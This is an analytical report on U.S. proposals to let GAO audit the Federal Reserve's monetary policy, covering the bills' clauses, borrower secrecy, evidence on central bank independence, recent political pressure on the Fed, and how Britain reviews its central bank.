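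Neither bill is law as of December 2026. Their official entries show no action since the House sent Massie's bill to its Oversight Committee and the Senate sent Paul's to its Banking Committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The text of the U.S. Senate's bill is four pages long and nearly identical to the version that a House committee approved in 2016. Its main clauses work as follows:

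- **Section 2(a)** orders GAO to complete an audit of the Board and the Reserve Banks within 12 months of the bill becoming law.
- **Section 2(b)** gives GAO another 90 days to report its findings to Congress, with any recommendations for changes in law or practice. Any member of Congress may have the report.
- **Section 2(c)** deletes the second sentence of section 714(b), which contains all four exclusions. This change is permanent, so GAO could go on auditing monetary policy after the first audit.
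- **Section 2(d)(1)** deletes subsection (f), including its four permitted purposes and its secrecy rule for borrowers' names. It also removes references to subsection (f) elsewhere in section 714.
- **Section 2(d)(2)** adjusts the Federal Reserve Act so that the Fed's own disclosure rules still work once subsection (f) has gone.

The bill requires a first audit but does not list any questions for GAO to answer. In 2010, Congress gave GAO five things to assess about a defined set of programs, and the work took almost a year. GAO could not cover everything the Fed does in the same time, so it would have to choose what to examine, probably after talking to the most interested members of Congress. The bill would allow GAO to test the controls on bond trading or to assess whether the Fed raised interest rates too late.

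The bill also drops protections that the campaign once accepted. Vitter's amendment kept unreleased transcripts out of audits, delayed the release of market records and required only findings and conclusions from GAO. The 2025 bill does not shield transcripts or delay GAO's access to anything, and it provides for recommendations. GAO could therefore recommend a different approach to interest rates, although the Fed would not have to follow it.

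The bill would also weaken the three safeguards Bowsher requested. GAO's page on his testimony lists his request as implemented because the Dodd-Frank Act protected borrowers' names and loan details. The bill deletes subsection (f), which contains those protections.

The full-audit bill would reduce GAO's power in one respect. GAO can currently demand records from firms that borrow from a credit facility, because section 714(d)(3) grants that access for audits under subsections (e) and (f). The bill strikes out "or (f)", so GAO would still have the Fed's own files but could no longer use this section to get records from a broad facility's borrowers. The drafters may not have intended this. They seem to have treated subsection (f) as a set of limits that repeal would make unnecessary, though it also gives GAO powers.

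### Which names would stay secret

Several rules protect borrowers' identities, and the bill would remove only one of them outright.

| Rule | If the bill became law |
|---|---|
| GAO may not tell anyone, including Congress, who used a facility until the publication delay ends | Repealed |
| GAO may not disclose information identifying an open bank or a bank's customer | Kept, but GAO may tell the responsible congressional committees |
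| The Fed must publish names one year after ending a facility, and about two years after a discount window loan or open market transaction | Kept |
| The names are confidential until the Fed has to publish them, including under the Freedom of Information Act | Kept, though it is less clear that this binds GAO |

The public would probably learn borrowers' names at about the same time as now. The main change is that GAO could give the names to members of the responsible committees while a program was still lending. This may matter little for credit facilities, because the Fed must already identify recipients to two committees within seven days of authorizing the help. It matters more for the discount window, where a leak that a bank had borrowed could frighten its creditors.

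Borrowers that are neither banks nor bank customers would depend on the Federal Reserve Act's confidentiality rule. None of these rules would protect foreign central banks, although protecting them was the first of Bowsher's safeguards.

The cost of a full audit is too small to be a serious objection. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2015* (2016) includes the Congressional Budget Office's 2016 cost estimate for the nearly identical bill. CBO expected GAO to spend $5 million over five years, including on further audits that members of Congress would request. It also expected the Fed's own extra costs to reduce federal revenue by about $3 million over ten years.

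### Three complaints that call for different audits

Supporters of the bill agree on the text, but they do not all want the same thing from it.

| Complaint | Prominent supporters | What an auditor would need to examine | Does GAO need the repeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed creates money at its own discretion | Ron Paul, Rand Paul, Massie, Broun | The effects of interest rates and bond purchases on prices, savings and incomes | Yes |
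| The Fed helped large banks | Sanders | Who borrowed, on what terms, and who had a conflict of interest | Mostly not |
| Congress must oversee a power it delegated | Darrell Issa, Blake Farenthold, Richard Shelby | Whether the Fed kept to its powers and met the goals Congress set | In part |

Rand Paul told the Senate in 2016 that the Fed's low interest rates were a form of price control that had contributed to the housing bubble. He also argued that new money reaches banks and big companies first, so they can buy assets before prices rise. Broun, a Georgia Republican, blamed the Fed for the dollar losing 95 percent of its value since 1913. To investigate complaints like these, GAO would have to review the merits of monetary policy.

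Confidential files probably would not help much with this. The figures on prices, incomes and interest rates are public, and economists can study the effects of bond purchases without GAO. The files would show what officials expected to happen, which is useful for judging whether their decisions were reasonable. But Ron Paul mainly disputes whether a central bank should have this discretion at all, and no audit could settle that. Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, told the House in 2012 that Paul openly wanted to abolish the Fed and should introduce a bill to do that instead.

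Sanders's complaint is much easier to audit. In 2010 he asked why the chief executive of Goldman Sachs had attended a meeting at the New York Fed when the government decided to rescue AIG, a rescue from which Goldman received $13 billion. He also asked why Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board of directors, could sit on Goldman's board and buy its shares while the New York Fed was dealing with Goldman's application to become a bank holding company. A process review could examine both questions. Congress could have GAO examine similar questions about future programs by adding conflicts of interest to the list of purposes in subsection (f), without extending audits to monetary policy.

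The constitutional claim rests on Article I, which gives Congress the power to coin money and regulate its value. Issa, a California Republican who managed the 2012 debate for the bill's supporters, said Congress had made the Fed independent of the Treasury but never of Congress. Farenthold, a Texas Republican, said Congress had a duty to oversee the power it had handed over. Broun went further in the 2014 debate and called the delegation of that power unconstitutional (Congressional Record, *Federal Reserve Transparency Act of 2014*, 2014).

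Frank answered that the Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war on Canada, and that wise people choose which powers to use. His position is stronger. Article I supports Congress's right to audit anything the Fed does, but Congress wrote the exclusion itself and can repeal it at any time, so the constitutional argument does not show that it must. If Broun were right that Congress could not delegate the power, an audit would not solve the problem.

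Shelby, an Alabama Republican, made a stronger version of the argument in 2010. He said that Congress had made the Fed independent because it considered monetary policy a technical task that did not put taxpayers at risk. He argued that the Fed had then used that independence to shield bailouts and other spending decisions, which elected officials should control. This is a good reason to audit a rescue, even when the Federal Open Market Committee orders the transactions, but not to audit an ordinary change in interest rates.

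Some of the 2025 sponsors had a more immediate target in Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair. *Sens. Rick Scott, Rand Paul Lead Effort to Audit the Fed* (2025), from the office of Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, linked the Senate bill to Powell's record. Scott criticized Powell over inflation, financial losses and a $2.5 billion renovation of the Fed's headquarters, and said it was time for him to go. GAO does not need a new law to look into a building project, since it can already audit the Fed for waste, fraud and abuse, according to the Congressional Research Service. Statements like Scott's also make it harder to reassure opponents, who fear that politicians would use audits to pressure the Fed.

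### What a full audit would add to the public record

Supporters often say the public does not know where the Fed's money goes. This was largely true in 2009, when Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, refused to tell Congress who had borrowed. It was much less true by 2016, when Rand Paul asked the Senate, "Who is receiving the loans from the Fed today?" By then the Fed had published the crisis loans and was naming discount window borrowers after a delay. A full audit would not give the public these names much sooner.

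Broun argued that a full audit was necessary because a partial one had exposed $16 trillion of secret loans. But that figure counts renewed loans many times over, and the Fed had published the borrowers' names and the loan amounts more than seven months before GAO's report.

*Auditing the Federal Reserve*, by Citizens Against Government Waste, which supports the bill, objects that the Fed's outside auditor may not evaluate the values the Fed assigns to its assets. This is misleading, because the auditor does check those values against the Board's accounting rules. GAO could usefully examine whether the rules are good, but doing so would not uncover a hidden loss, because the notes to the accounts already disclose how the recorded values differ from market prices.

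The case is somewhat better for the swap lines, which Vitter and Massie both raised. On the day of the 2010 votes, Dodd told the Senate that the Fed had agreed to publish its new contracts with foreign central banks and to report each bank's use of them weekly. These disclosures cover the terms and amounts, but not the negotiations or the reasons for choosing one country over another, which repeal would let GAO examine.

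Rand Paul said in 2016 that the Fed was paying large commercial banks $12 billion a year in interest on their reserves, and he asked whether anyone involved in setting the payments had a conflict of interest. The Fed publishes the interest rate, but GAO cannot check how officials set it, because the audit exclusion specifically covers interest on deposits.

The Fed's minutes and transcripts can be revealing. Vitter's best evidence of secrecy was a 2004 remark by Alan Greenspan, who worried that explaining the arguments to outsiders might mean losing control of "a process that only we fully understand". Vitter was quoting from records the Fed had released, but they came out years after the decisions they described, too late for Congress to use them to question the officials responsible.

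The strongest argument for an audit is that GAO can interview officials and ask for files, while outsiders can only read what was written down and published. In its 2011 audit, GAO learned of informal consultations before the UBS rescue and a missing record on AIG's conduit, neither of which an outsider could have discovered from published minutes and loan data. It might find similar gaps in how the Fed runs its bond purchases or protects inside information.

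Even so, a full audit could add more judgment than new facts. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress has not assigned any group with expertise in monetary policy to evaluate the Fed's actions. GAO could try to do this, and its 2026 report on the Main Street loans shows that it can do serious statistical work. But well-informed economists often disagree about the decisions GAO would be reviewing, and Congress would have to decide how much weight to give GAO's opinion.

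## The argument that auditing policy would weaken independence

Fed officials accept audits of their accounts, bank supervision and emergency lending, but they oppose letting GAO judge interest-rate decisions. Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell, who led the Fed in turn from 2006 to May 2026, gave much the same reasons for this. The evidence for those reasons ranges from good to very thin.

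### What the officials said

In July 2012, a week before the House first passed a full-audit bill, Bernanke told members that the bill was basically fine except for its repeal of the monetary policy exclusion, according to the House Committee on Financial Services' *Monetary Policy and the State of the Economy* (2013). He then described a "nightmare scenario" in which a future chair raises the federal funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point, and a member of the committee who dislikes the increase sends GAO to collect the records and transcripts and to give "an independent opinion on whether or not that was the right decision". Bernanke expected this to have a "chilling effect".

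In a letter to House leaders, Yellen (2015) warned against "real-time second guessing of policy decisions". She predicted greater fear of inflation, higher market interest rates, a weaker position for the dollar and less financial stability. The bill she opposed went further than Audit the Fed, because it would also have made the Fed adopt a mathematical rule for setting interest rates and face a GAO review whenever it broke the rule.

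Powell (2015) said in *"Audit the Fed" and Other Proposals*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, that GAO might end up "recommending its own course for monetary policy". He thought frequent investigations would inhibit debate at the Fed's meetings. He also expected little benefit, since the Fed announces its decisions immediately and people around the world analyze them the same day.

Put together, the argument makes four claims:

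1. Central banks that politicians cannot direct deliver lower inflation.
2. Members of Congress would use audits of monetary policy to put pressure on the Fed.
3. Officials would argue less openly if they knew an auditor would examine what they said.
4. No narrower safeguard would avoid these harms.

The officials mostly left the last claim unstated, but the argument depends on it. Without it, the other three claims show only that Congress should design a policy audit carefully. Powell even conceded that oversight of monetary policy "no doubt could be improved".

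### Independence and inflation

The standard theory comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which describes a problem economists call time inconsistency. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms sign wage contracts on that basis. Once they have signed, unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and firms hire more people, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Workers and firms anticipate this, so they expect high inflation from the start.

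Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation brings extra jobs worth 4 units to the country, and that inflation of π percent does damage worth π²/2 units. If people expect inflation of πᵉ percent, the country's payoff is:

Payoff = 4 × (π − πᵉ) − π²/2

| People expect | Government chooses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 |

Whatever inflation rate people expect, the government does best by choosing 4 percent, because above that rate further inflation does more damage than the extra jobs are worth. People work this out and expect 4 percent. The country therefore ends up with 4 percent inflation and no extra jobs, which is 8 units worse than if the government could have kept its promise.

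If the government instead hands the decision to a central bank that values the extra jobs at only 1 unit per point, the bank chooses 1 percent inflation, people expect 1 percent, and the country loses only half a unit. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed this solution in 1985. Its drawback is that a central bank that cares less about jobs will also do less to fight a recession.

The best-known evidence seems to fit the theory. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment.

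The evidence is weaker than Yellen suggested when, as Bloomberg quoted her, she told the Senate in 2015, "Beyond a shadow of a doubt, independent central banks perform better." Sixteen countries make a small sample, and a country whose voters hate inflation may both free its central bank and elect governments that keep prices stable. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that a financial industry opposed to inflation explains both independence and low inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, found that independence explained almost none of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences, such as openness to trade. In developing countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found no link between inflation and legal independence, but how often a country replaced the head of its central bank predicted inflation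 better.

Studying changes within one country avoids some of these problems. When the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates in May 1997, investors' long-run inflation expectations, judging by bond prices, fell by about half a percentage point within weeks. British voters had not suddenly become more opposed to inflation, so the new arrangement probably caused most of the fall.

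Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count personal contacts between U.S. presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Contacts need not involve pressure, but tapes and diaries show that Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Drechsel used that episode to distinguish pressure from ordinary conversation, then estimated the economic effects of similar surges. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raised the price level by roughly 7 or 8 percent over the following decade and did not increase output.

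The direction of that result is more believable than its size. The method relies heavily on one president, Nixon, who also froze wages and prices and ended the dollar's link to gold in the same period.

Politicians can move interest-rate expectations without private contact. Bianchi, Gómez-Cram, Kind and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, measured trading in interest-rate futures in the minutes around tweets in which Donald Trump criticized the Fed. Across all the tweets, traders lowered the rates they expected by a total of about a tenth of a percentage point.

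This evidence makes a good but not conclusive case for keeping politicians away from interest-rate decisions. It is much less relevant to audits, because the indexes of independence measure things like who appoints the governor and who sets the interest rate, not whether an auditor may review the decision afterwards.

The theory is also compatible with outside review. Walsh (1995) showed in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* that a penalty for inflation can solve the problem too. In the example above, a central bank that shares the government's goals but loses 4 units for each point of inflation will choose zero inflation. GAO cannot fine anyone, but an auditor who reported on whether the Fed had kept inflation low would push the Fed in the same direction as the penalty. An auditor working for politicians who wanted low interest rates before an election would push the Fed toward higher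 inflation.

### How an audit could carry pressure

GAO can only recommend changes, but the officials worry about effects that could come before any recommendation. In July 2009 Bernanke told Congress that, because members can ask for reviews, "reviews or the threat of reviews" could look like attempts to influence policy (testimony reposted in Elfenbein 2009). Investors might then conclude that the Fed would hesitate to raise interest rates. They would expect more inflation and demand higher interest on long-term bonds, even if no official changed a vote.

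The federal government owes the public about $30 trillion. If investors responded to policy audits by demanding an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest, the government's interest bill would eventually rise by about $30 billion a year, far more than the audits themselves would cost. Nobody has measured whether investors would react this way. The House votes of 2012 and 2014 are a poor test because few people expected either bill to become law.

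Congress already has more direct ways to pressure the Fed than audits. The Fed chair testifies about monetary policy twice a year, and Congress can rewrite the Fed's mandate at any time. At the 2012 hearing, the committee's chairman, Spencer Bachus, recalled that a senator had told Bernanke the day before to get to work on the economy. President Nixon pressured Fed chair Arthur Burns when GAO could examine almost nothing at the Fed.

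The campaign's supporters also mostly want tighter money, while Fed officials worry about policy becoming too loose. At a hearing in February 2015, Yellen said that countries with excessive inflation had often kept policy too loose under political pressure (Fortune, 2015). If Ron Paul had chosen the subjects of the audits, they would probably have pushed inflation down. But the people who pass a law do not control who uses it later, and by 2025 the loudest demands were for lower interest rates.

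A GAO report could give criticism of the Fed more authority. The Fed can dismiss a senator's objection to a rate increase because senators are known to like low interest rates. It would have a much harder time dismissing an expert, nonpartisan agency that had read the files and concluded that the increase was a mistake. This seems a more convincing worry than the loss of time or the embarrassment of answering questions. But the worry depends on GAO reaching such conclusions, which it avoided even in its detailed audit of the AIG rescue.

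### The inquiries into the headquarters renovation

Since 2025 the Fed has faced more open political pressure than at any time in decades, and none of it has come through an audit of monetary policy. Some of it concerned the renovation of the Fed's headquarters. President Trump, who was demanding lower interest rates, visited the site in July 2025, and Powell corrected the president's cost estimate on camera. That same month, as criticism grew in Congress, Powell asked the Fed's inspector general to investigate the project.

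The Justice Department then opened a criminal investigation into whether Powell had lied to a Senate committee about the project. A judge threw out its subpoenas. On April 24, 2026, Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, closed the case. In a post quoted in The Daily Signal's *Justice Dept to Close Investigation of Federal Reserve Renovations* (2026), she said she expected the inspector general's report to help settle the questions behind the subpoenas "once and for all".

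The inspector general's report, *Evaluation of the Eccles-1951 Renovation Project Management and Construction Costs* (2026), came out at the end of September. The project's budget had grown from $1.317 billion in February 2020 to $2.381 billion in December 2024, and the construction portion had more than doubled. The Board had chosen a type of contract that lets the owner set a maximum price and makes the builder absorb any overruns, but it never set that price. It first received an estimate for all the construction nearly four years after awarding the contract. Quarterly reports repeatedly described the project as "on track" without a fixed budget or schedule to measure it against.

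Inflation, a shortage of bidders, design changes and a difficult site also raised costs. The inspector general found no reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime and no administrative misconduct. The Board accepted all seven recommendations, according to the inspector general's summary.

The critics were therefore right that the Fed had managed the project badly, although many of them probably cared more about interest rates than construction contracts. FinRegRag's *Glass Houses, Glass Atriums* argued in 2025 that a truly independent inspector general would have caught the problems early. It is fair to be concerned that the Board appoints its own inspector general. But the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Improve the Management of Its Renovation Projects* (2021) had covered this project four years before the dispute. Earlier reports on another Fed building, whose cost rose from $203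 million to $454 million, had found similar faults. The larger failure seems to be that the Board did not learn enough from these audits.

In this case a process audit partly protected the Fed, because it separated bad management from crime. That protection may not last, because a prosecutor could still try to use the audit's findings. Pirro's office was reviewing the report when it came out, according to *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (Rugaber, 2026). Powell's term as chair ended in May, but he has stayed on as a governor and says he will remain at least until he is convinced the investigation is over. As long as he stays, the president cannot fill his seat.

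### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Trump first tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Board. She denies it. Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, reports that prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026 and that no president had fired a Fed governor before.

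The Supreme Court ruled on June 29, 2026 that Cook could stay while her lawsuit continued (The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Federal Reserve governor*). The justices wrote that "the appearance of independence" matters to the Fed's design, as does actual independence. They did not decide whether the accusation would count as "cause" for removal. In a footnote, they suggested that the president could try again if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to respond.

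The White House took up that suggestion. On October 9 it set up a "committee of inquiry" and called Cook to a hearing on November 5 (PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*). Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser Kevin Hassett and two other Trump appointees. On November 6 the two sides jointly asked a judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

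Cook refused on November 17 to take part in the White House hearing, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision the White House had already made. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that officials have threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her. The hearing is now scheduled for December 14, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). As of early December 2026, Cook is still a governor.

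Formally, the two disputes concern a building and a mortgage, not monetary policy. The monetary policy exclusion offered no protection in either because it limits only GAO.

The two cases mostly show that the government can put pressure on the Fed without audits. A prosecutor can threaten an official with prison and a president can try to dismiss one, while GAO can only write a report. Repealing the exclusion would add a weak means of pressure to several strong ones. Laws that make governors harder to remove would probably protect the Fed's independence better than the exclusion does, especially given the evidence that inflation follows turnover among central bank heads.

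Still, the cases make Bernanke's nightmare scenario more plausible than it was in 2012. They suggest that politicians who want lower interest rates will use whatever complaint is available, and a GAO report criticizing a rate decision would be a convenient one. The law does not define "cause", so a president might cite an audit as evidence that a governor's judgment was incompetent and try to fire the governor, even if GAO could not make recommendations. If the courts eventually rejected this argument, the governor could still spend more than a year defending the seat, as Cook has.

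It is hard to know whether any of this has changed a vote on interest rates, because officials who gave in to pressure would not admit it, and those who wanted to cut rates for good economic reasons would look as if they had given in.

### What publication did to Fed meetings

There is unusually good evidence on whether public disclosure changes how Fed officials talk. The Fed had taped Federal Open Market Committee meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed it kept no lasting record of the discussions. In October 1993 they learned that the Fed had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them after about five years.

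Researchers can compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read it.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined whether members openly disagreed with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Formal votes hide much of this disagreement. In an earlier study of the transcripts, Meade found that members disagreed in discussion about 30 percent of the time but cast only about 7.5 percent of their votes against the decision. After 1993, members became less likely to voice disagreement in meetings. However, the effect of publishing the transcripts is hard to separate from other changes at the time. For example, the Fed began raising rates in February 1994, and members may simply have agreed about the increases.

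*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with this problem by comparing new members with experienced ones. New members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy should affect everyone alike. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the words in transcripts of nearly 150 meetings under Greenspan into topics, then measured how the gap between the two groups changed after 1993.

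After 1993, new members covered more topics and cited more figures when the Committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared better. But they joined less in the back-and-forth when it debated what to do about interest rates. To weigh these effects, the researchers measured whether later speakers took up the topics that a member had raised. New members became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from caution.

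That is a sensible measure of influence, but not of whether the Committee made better decisions. Members may echo a well-prepared speech when an awkward question that nobody asked would have been more useful. Levin and Skinner complained in 2024 that dissent had almost disappeared from the Committee's votes, which made it harder for Congress to learn what officials disagreed about. Dissents have since returned, with three at the December 2025 meeting.

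Powell was therefore partly right to predict that investigations would inhibit debate, but he left out the gain. Much of the inhibition he described also exists already, because members know the public will read their words in about five years. An audit would add most to it if GAO began within months of a meeting, asked for emails and draft memos as well as transcripts, and interviewed members about one another. Members might then argue more by telephone. An audit that began after the transcripts were published and relied mainly on them would add much less.

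### Safeguards short of a ban

The Fed's officials compared two choices, keeping the exclusion and repealing it. Congress has others.

One safeguard would be to make GAO wait several years before auditing a decision. Powell argued against frequent audits because the effects of monetary policy are "often only clear years later", which is also a good reason to hold audits late. In early 2027, for example, GAO could ask why the Fed kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already close to 8 percent. The Fed should by then have published the 2021 transcripts, and nobody could use the review to change the decision.

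Some audit supporters have wanted this kind of history. In testimony published by the Cato Institute, one of them called for a full evaluation of the Fed's decisions from 2002 to 2005, by then at least five years old, and their part in the housing bubble.

A delay would not remove all the pressure. If GAO condemned the low interest rates of 2003 while rates were low again, readers would take the report as a comment on current policy. Some governors would also still be in office when GAO reviewed their votes, because their terms are long. Powell, who led the Fed in 2021, could remain a governor until January 2028. But a five-year delay would rule out Bernanke's scenario, in which GAO starts work because somebody is angry about last week's rate increase.

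Congress could also limit who may ask for an audit. It could require the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees to agree, so that one unhappy legislator could not start one. But either party could then block an audit that might embarrass its own president.

A fixed timetable avoids that problem because nobody has to request a review. Andrew Levin, a Dartmouth economist and former Fed staff member, told Marketplace's *A different take on 'Audit the Fed'* (2016) that he opposed the Audit the Fed bills because they could expose particular decisions to political interference, but that he wanted "a regular annual review". If GAO reviews the Fed every year, investors can't infer what Congress wants from the start of a review. An annual review would still cover very recent decisions, so it addresses the worry about who chooses the timing better than it addresses Yellen's worry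 about second-guessing. A review every five years, covering a period that had ended some time before, would come closer to addressing both.

Levin and Skinner suggest three further approaches. They accept that politicians should not interfere in particular decisions, and that a legislature may be too slow to review tactics in the middle of a crisis. Their complaint is that the Fed's methods have changed greatly since the 1970s while Congress's oversight has not. The Fed began its bond purchases of 2020–22 without giving Congress an analysis of the costs and benefits or an assessment of the risks. The market value of its securities then fell by $1.4 trillion between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023. (That figure does not count whatever the purchases did for jobs and borrowing costs, so it cannot show on its own that they were a mistake.)

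Their first suggestion, to strengthen the Fed's reports to Congress, seems the safest of the three because it needs no outside judge. If the Fed had to publish its estimate of possible losses when it began a bond program, anyone could later compare the estimate with the result. Officials might write more cautiously, but they would be defending their own forecasts rather than trying to satisfy an auditor.

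The second is to give Congress secure access to sensitive information inside the Fed. Levin and Skinner compare the Fed with the intelligence agencies, which operated largely out of view until Congress built effective ways to oversee them. They date effective oversight to the early 1990s, although both chambers had created intelligence committees by 1977. The comparison shows that legislators can handle secrets, but this proposal is the most likely to produce the harms Fed officials fear. Members of Congress who saw the Committee's debates in progress could try to influence them without leaving a public trace, which might be worse than a published audit.

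The third is for congressional watchdogs to review the Fed's monetary policy from outside. Levin and Skinner want Congress to examine changes in policy and strategy after the fact. Reviewers could check whether the Fed had considered the risk of losses before it bought trillions of dollars of bonds, and whether its reasons fit the evidence it had. GAO applied roughly this test of reasonableness to the AIG rescue. Congress could also bar GAO from recommending an interest rate or a size for future purchases, which would meet Powell's objection that GAO might set out its own policy.

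A narrower change would let GAO investigate leaks and insider trading, which the exclusion now makes difficult. In 2021 the presidents of the Dallas and Boston Reserve Banks left office after the press reported on their trading in 2020, when the Fed was intervening heavily in markets. An auditor checking whether an official had traded on knowledge of a coming decision would need to see who heard about the decision and when. Bernanke, Yellen and Powell gave no reason to keep that information from GAO except the general risk that members would speak less freely. A rule that let GAO examine only leaks, trading and controls would give politicians very little to use against an interest-rate decision.

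## How other countries review their central banks' decisions

Other democracies with independent central banks have arrangements that fall between a ban on policy audits and a full audit. In Sweden and Australia, outside experts appointed for the task, rather than the legislature's auditors, judge whether past interest-rate decisions were right. Fed officials feared that GAO would make the same kind of judgment.

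### What Britain's auditor may examine

The National Audit Office (NAO) does for the British Parliament roughly what GAO does for Congress. Section 7D, which Parliament added to the *Bank of England Act 1998* in 2016, allows it to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which the Bank of England uses its resources. The NAO may not examine the merits of policy decisions by the committees that set interest rates, regulate banks and watch for risks to the financial system.

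This restriction mostly rules out a single question, whereas the American exclusion rules out whole subjects. The NAO can check whether the Bank has the right staff and systems to support its interest-rate decisions, as long as it does not judge the decisions themselves. Morse suggested something similar for GAO in 1977.

The law gives the NAO more freedom to review how the Bank of England handles failing banks. The Bank can take control of a failing bank, sell it or impose losses on its investors. Once it has used these powers on a firm, the NAO may examine the merits of the decisions behind their use. In March 2023, for example, the Bank sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1, so the NAO could in principle examine whether that was the right choice. The exception also covers the Bank's part in special insolvency procedures, so the NAO can review some decisions to let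 a firm fail. But if the Bank decides not to use any of these powers, the NAO may not examine the merits of that choice.

The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding between the National Audit Office and the Bank* adds some voluntary limits on the NAO's reviews. The NAO "does not expect to second-guess expert decisions" and will usually not review the merits of decisions about individual banks, swap lines with foreign central banks, or the collateral rules for the Bank's lending. GAO has more freedom to review collateral rules.

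The memorandum also covers disagreements between the two sides about where policy begins. The Bank's board, the Court of Directors, must object in writing. The head of the NAO must reply in writing but can then go ahead anyway, and either side may publish the letters. This seems a good design because the Bank cannot block the auditor, but the auditor has to defend its position in a letter that may be made public.

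In practice, the National Audit Office (NAO) has chosen subjects far from interest rates. Its *Progress delivering the 'One Mission, One Bank' strategy* (2017) examined an internal strategy, and *Managing the Bank of England's Central Services* (2018) examined the cost and efficiency of support services. *Bank of England* (2024) covered legal, ethical and staff compliance risks. *Bank of England's Real-Time Gross Settlement System Renewal Programme* (2025) concluded that the Bank had achieved value for money in renewing a major payment system. These reports are useful, but they do not help determine whether the Bank raised interest rates too late in 2021.

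### Reviews that the Bank of England commissions

The Bank of England examines its own policies through its Independent Evaluation Office. The Bank set up the office in September 2014, and it reports to the chair of the Court, independently of the departments it evaluates (Ashley and Paterson, 2016, *The Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office*).

In July 2019 the Court asked the office to evaluate quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds to lower long-term interest rates. The evaluation covered purchases from 2009 to 2016 and came out in January 2021. It found that the Bank had carried out the program "effectively" but had "important knowledge gaps", according to Bloomberg's *BOE Vows to Improve its Public Explanation for $1.2 Trillion QE*.

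The office's director, Melissa Davey, described those gaps to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee the next month (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Research had focused on how the purchases affected financial markets, and much less on how they affected growth and inflation. The Bank's work on the tool had also tapered off when the tool was not in use, so in 2016 staff had to work fairly quickly to design a program for buying corporate bonds.

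The committee's chair asked whether the gaps were "a little alarming". He also asked why the Bank had chosen to buy the same amount of bonds as the government needed to borrow. Davey said that was probably a question for the Bank's policymakers, and the chair replied, "I thought that you would dodge that one." A full merits review would have had to explain why the Bank chose that amount.

British inflation reached 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. In 2023 the Bank's Court of Directors invited former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. The terms of reference specified a forward-looking study "rather than an ex-post review of policy decisions".

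Bernanke still had unusually close access. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes about 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank before its November 2023 decision. He attended the meetings where the committee discussed and made that decision. The Bank evidently thought an outsider could watch a live debate without harming it. But committee members knew he would not be judging their votes, so his visit is little guide to how they would have behaved in front of an auditor who might judge them.

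The review found that some key software was out of date and that the Bank's main economic model had significant shortcomings. The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and British forecasters. Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank committed to acting on all of them.

Some economists thought the review was too gentle. *The Bernanke Review*, edited by Aikman and Barwell, collected responses from people who follow the Bank closely. Chris Giles of the Financial Times compared Bernanke to a management consultant who recommends changes that executives already want. Another economist, who is unnamed, said that inflation had surged because of the Bank's judgments about the economy and its bond purchases, and that presenting the forecasts differently would not have changed those judgments.

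In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's forecast errors but argue that it was also slow to react. The errors kept growing in the same direction, and the Bank could have used this pattern to correct later forecasts.

These criticisms seem largely fair, though they apply more to the Court than to Bernanke. The Court, which is the Bank's own board, wrote the terms of reference and left out the question most people were asking.

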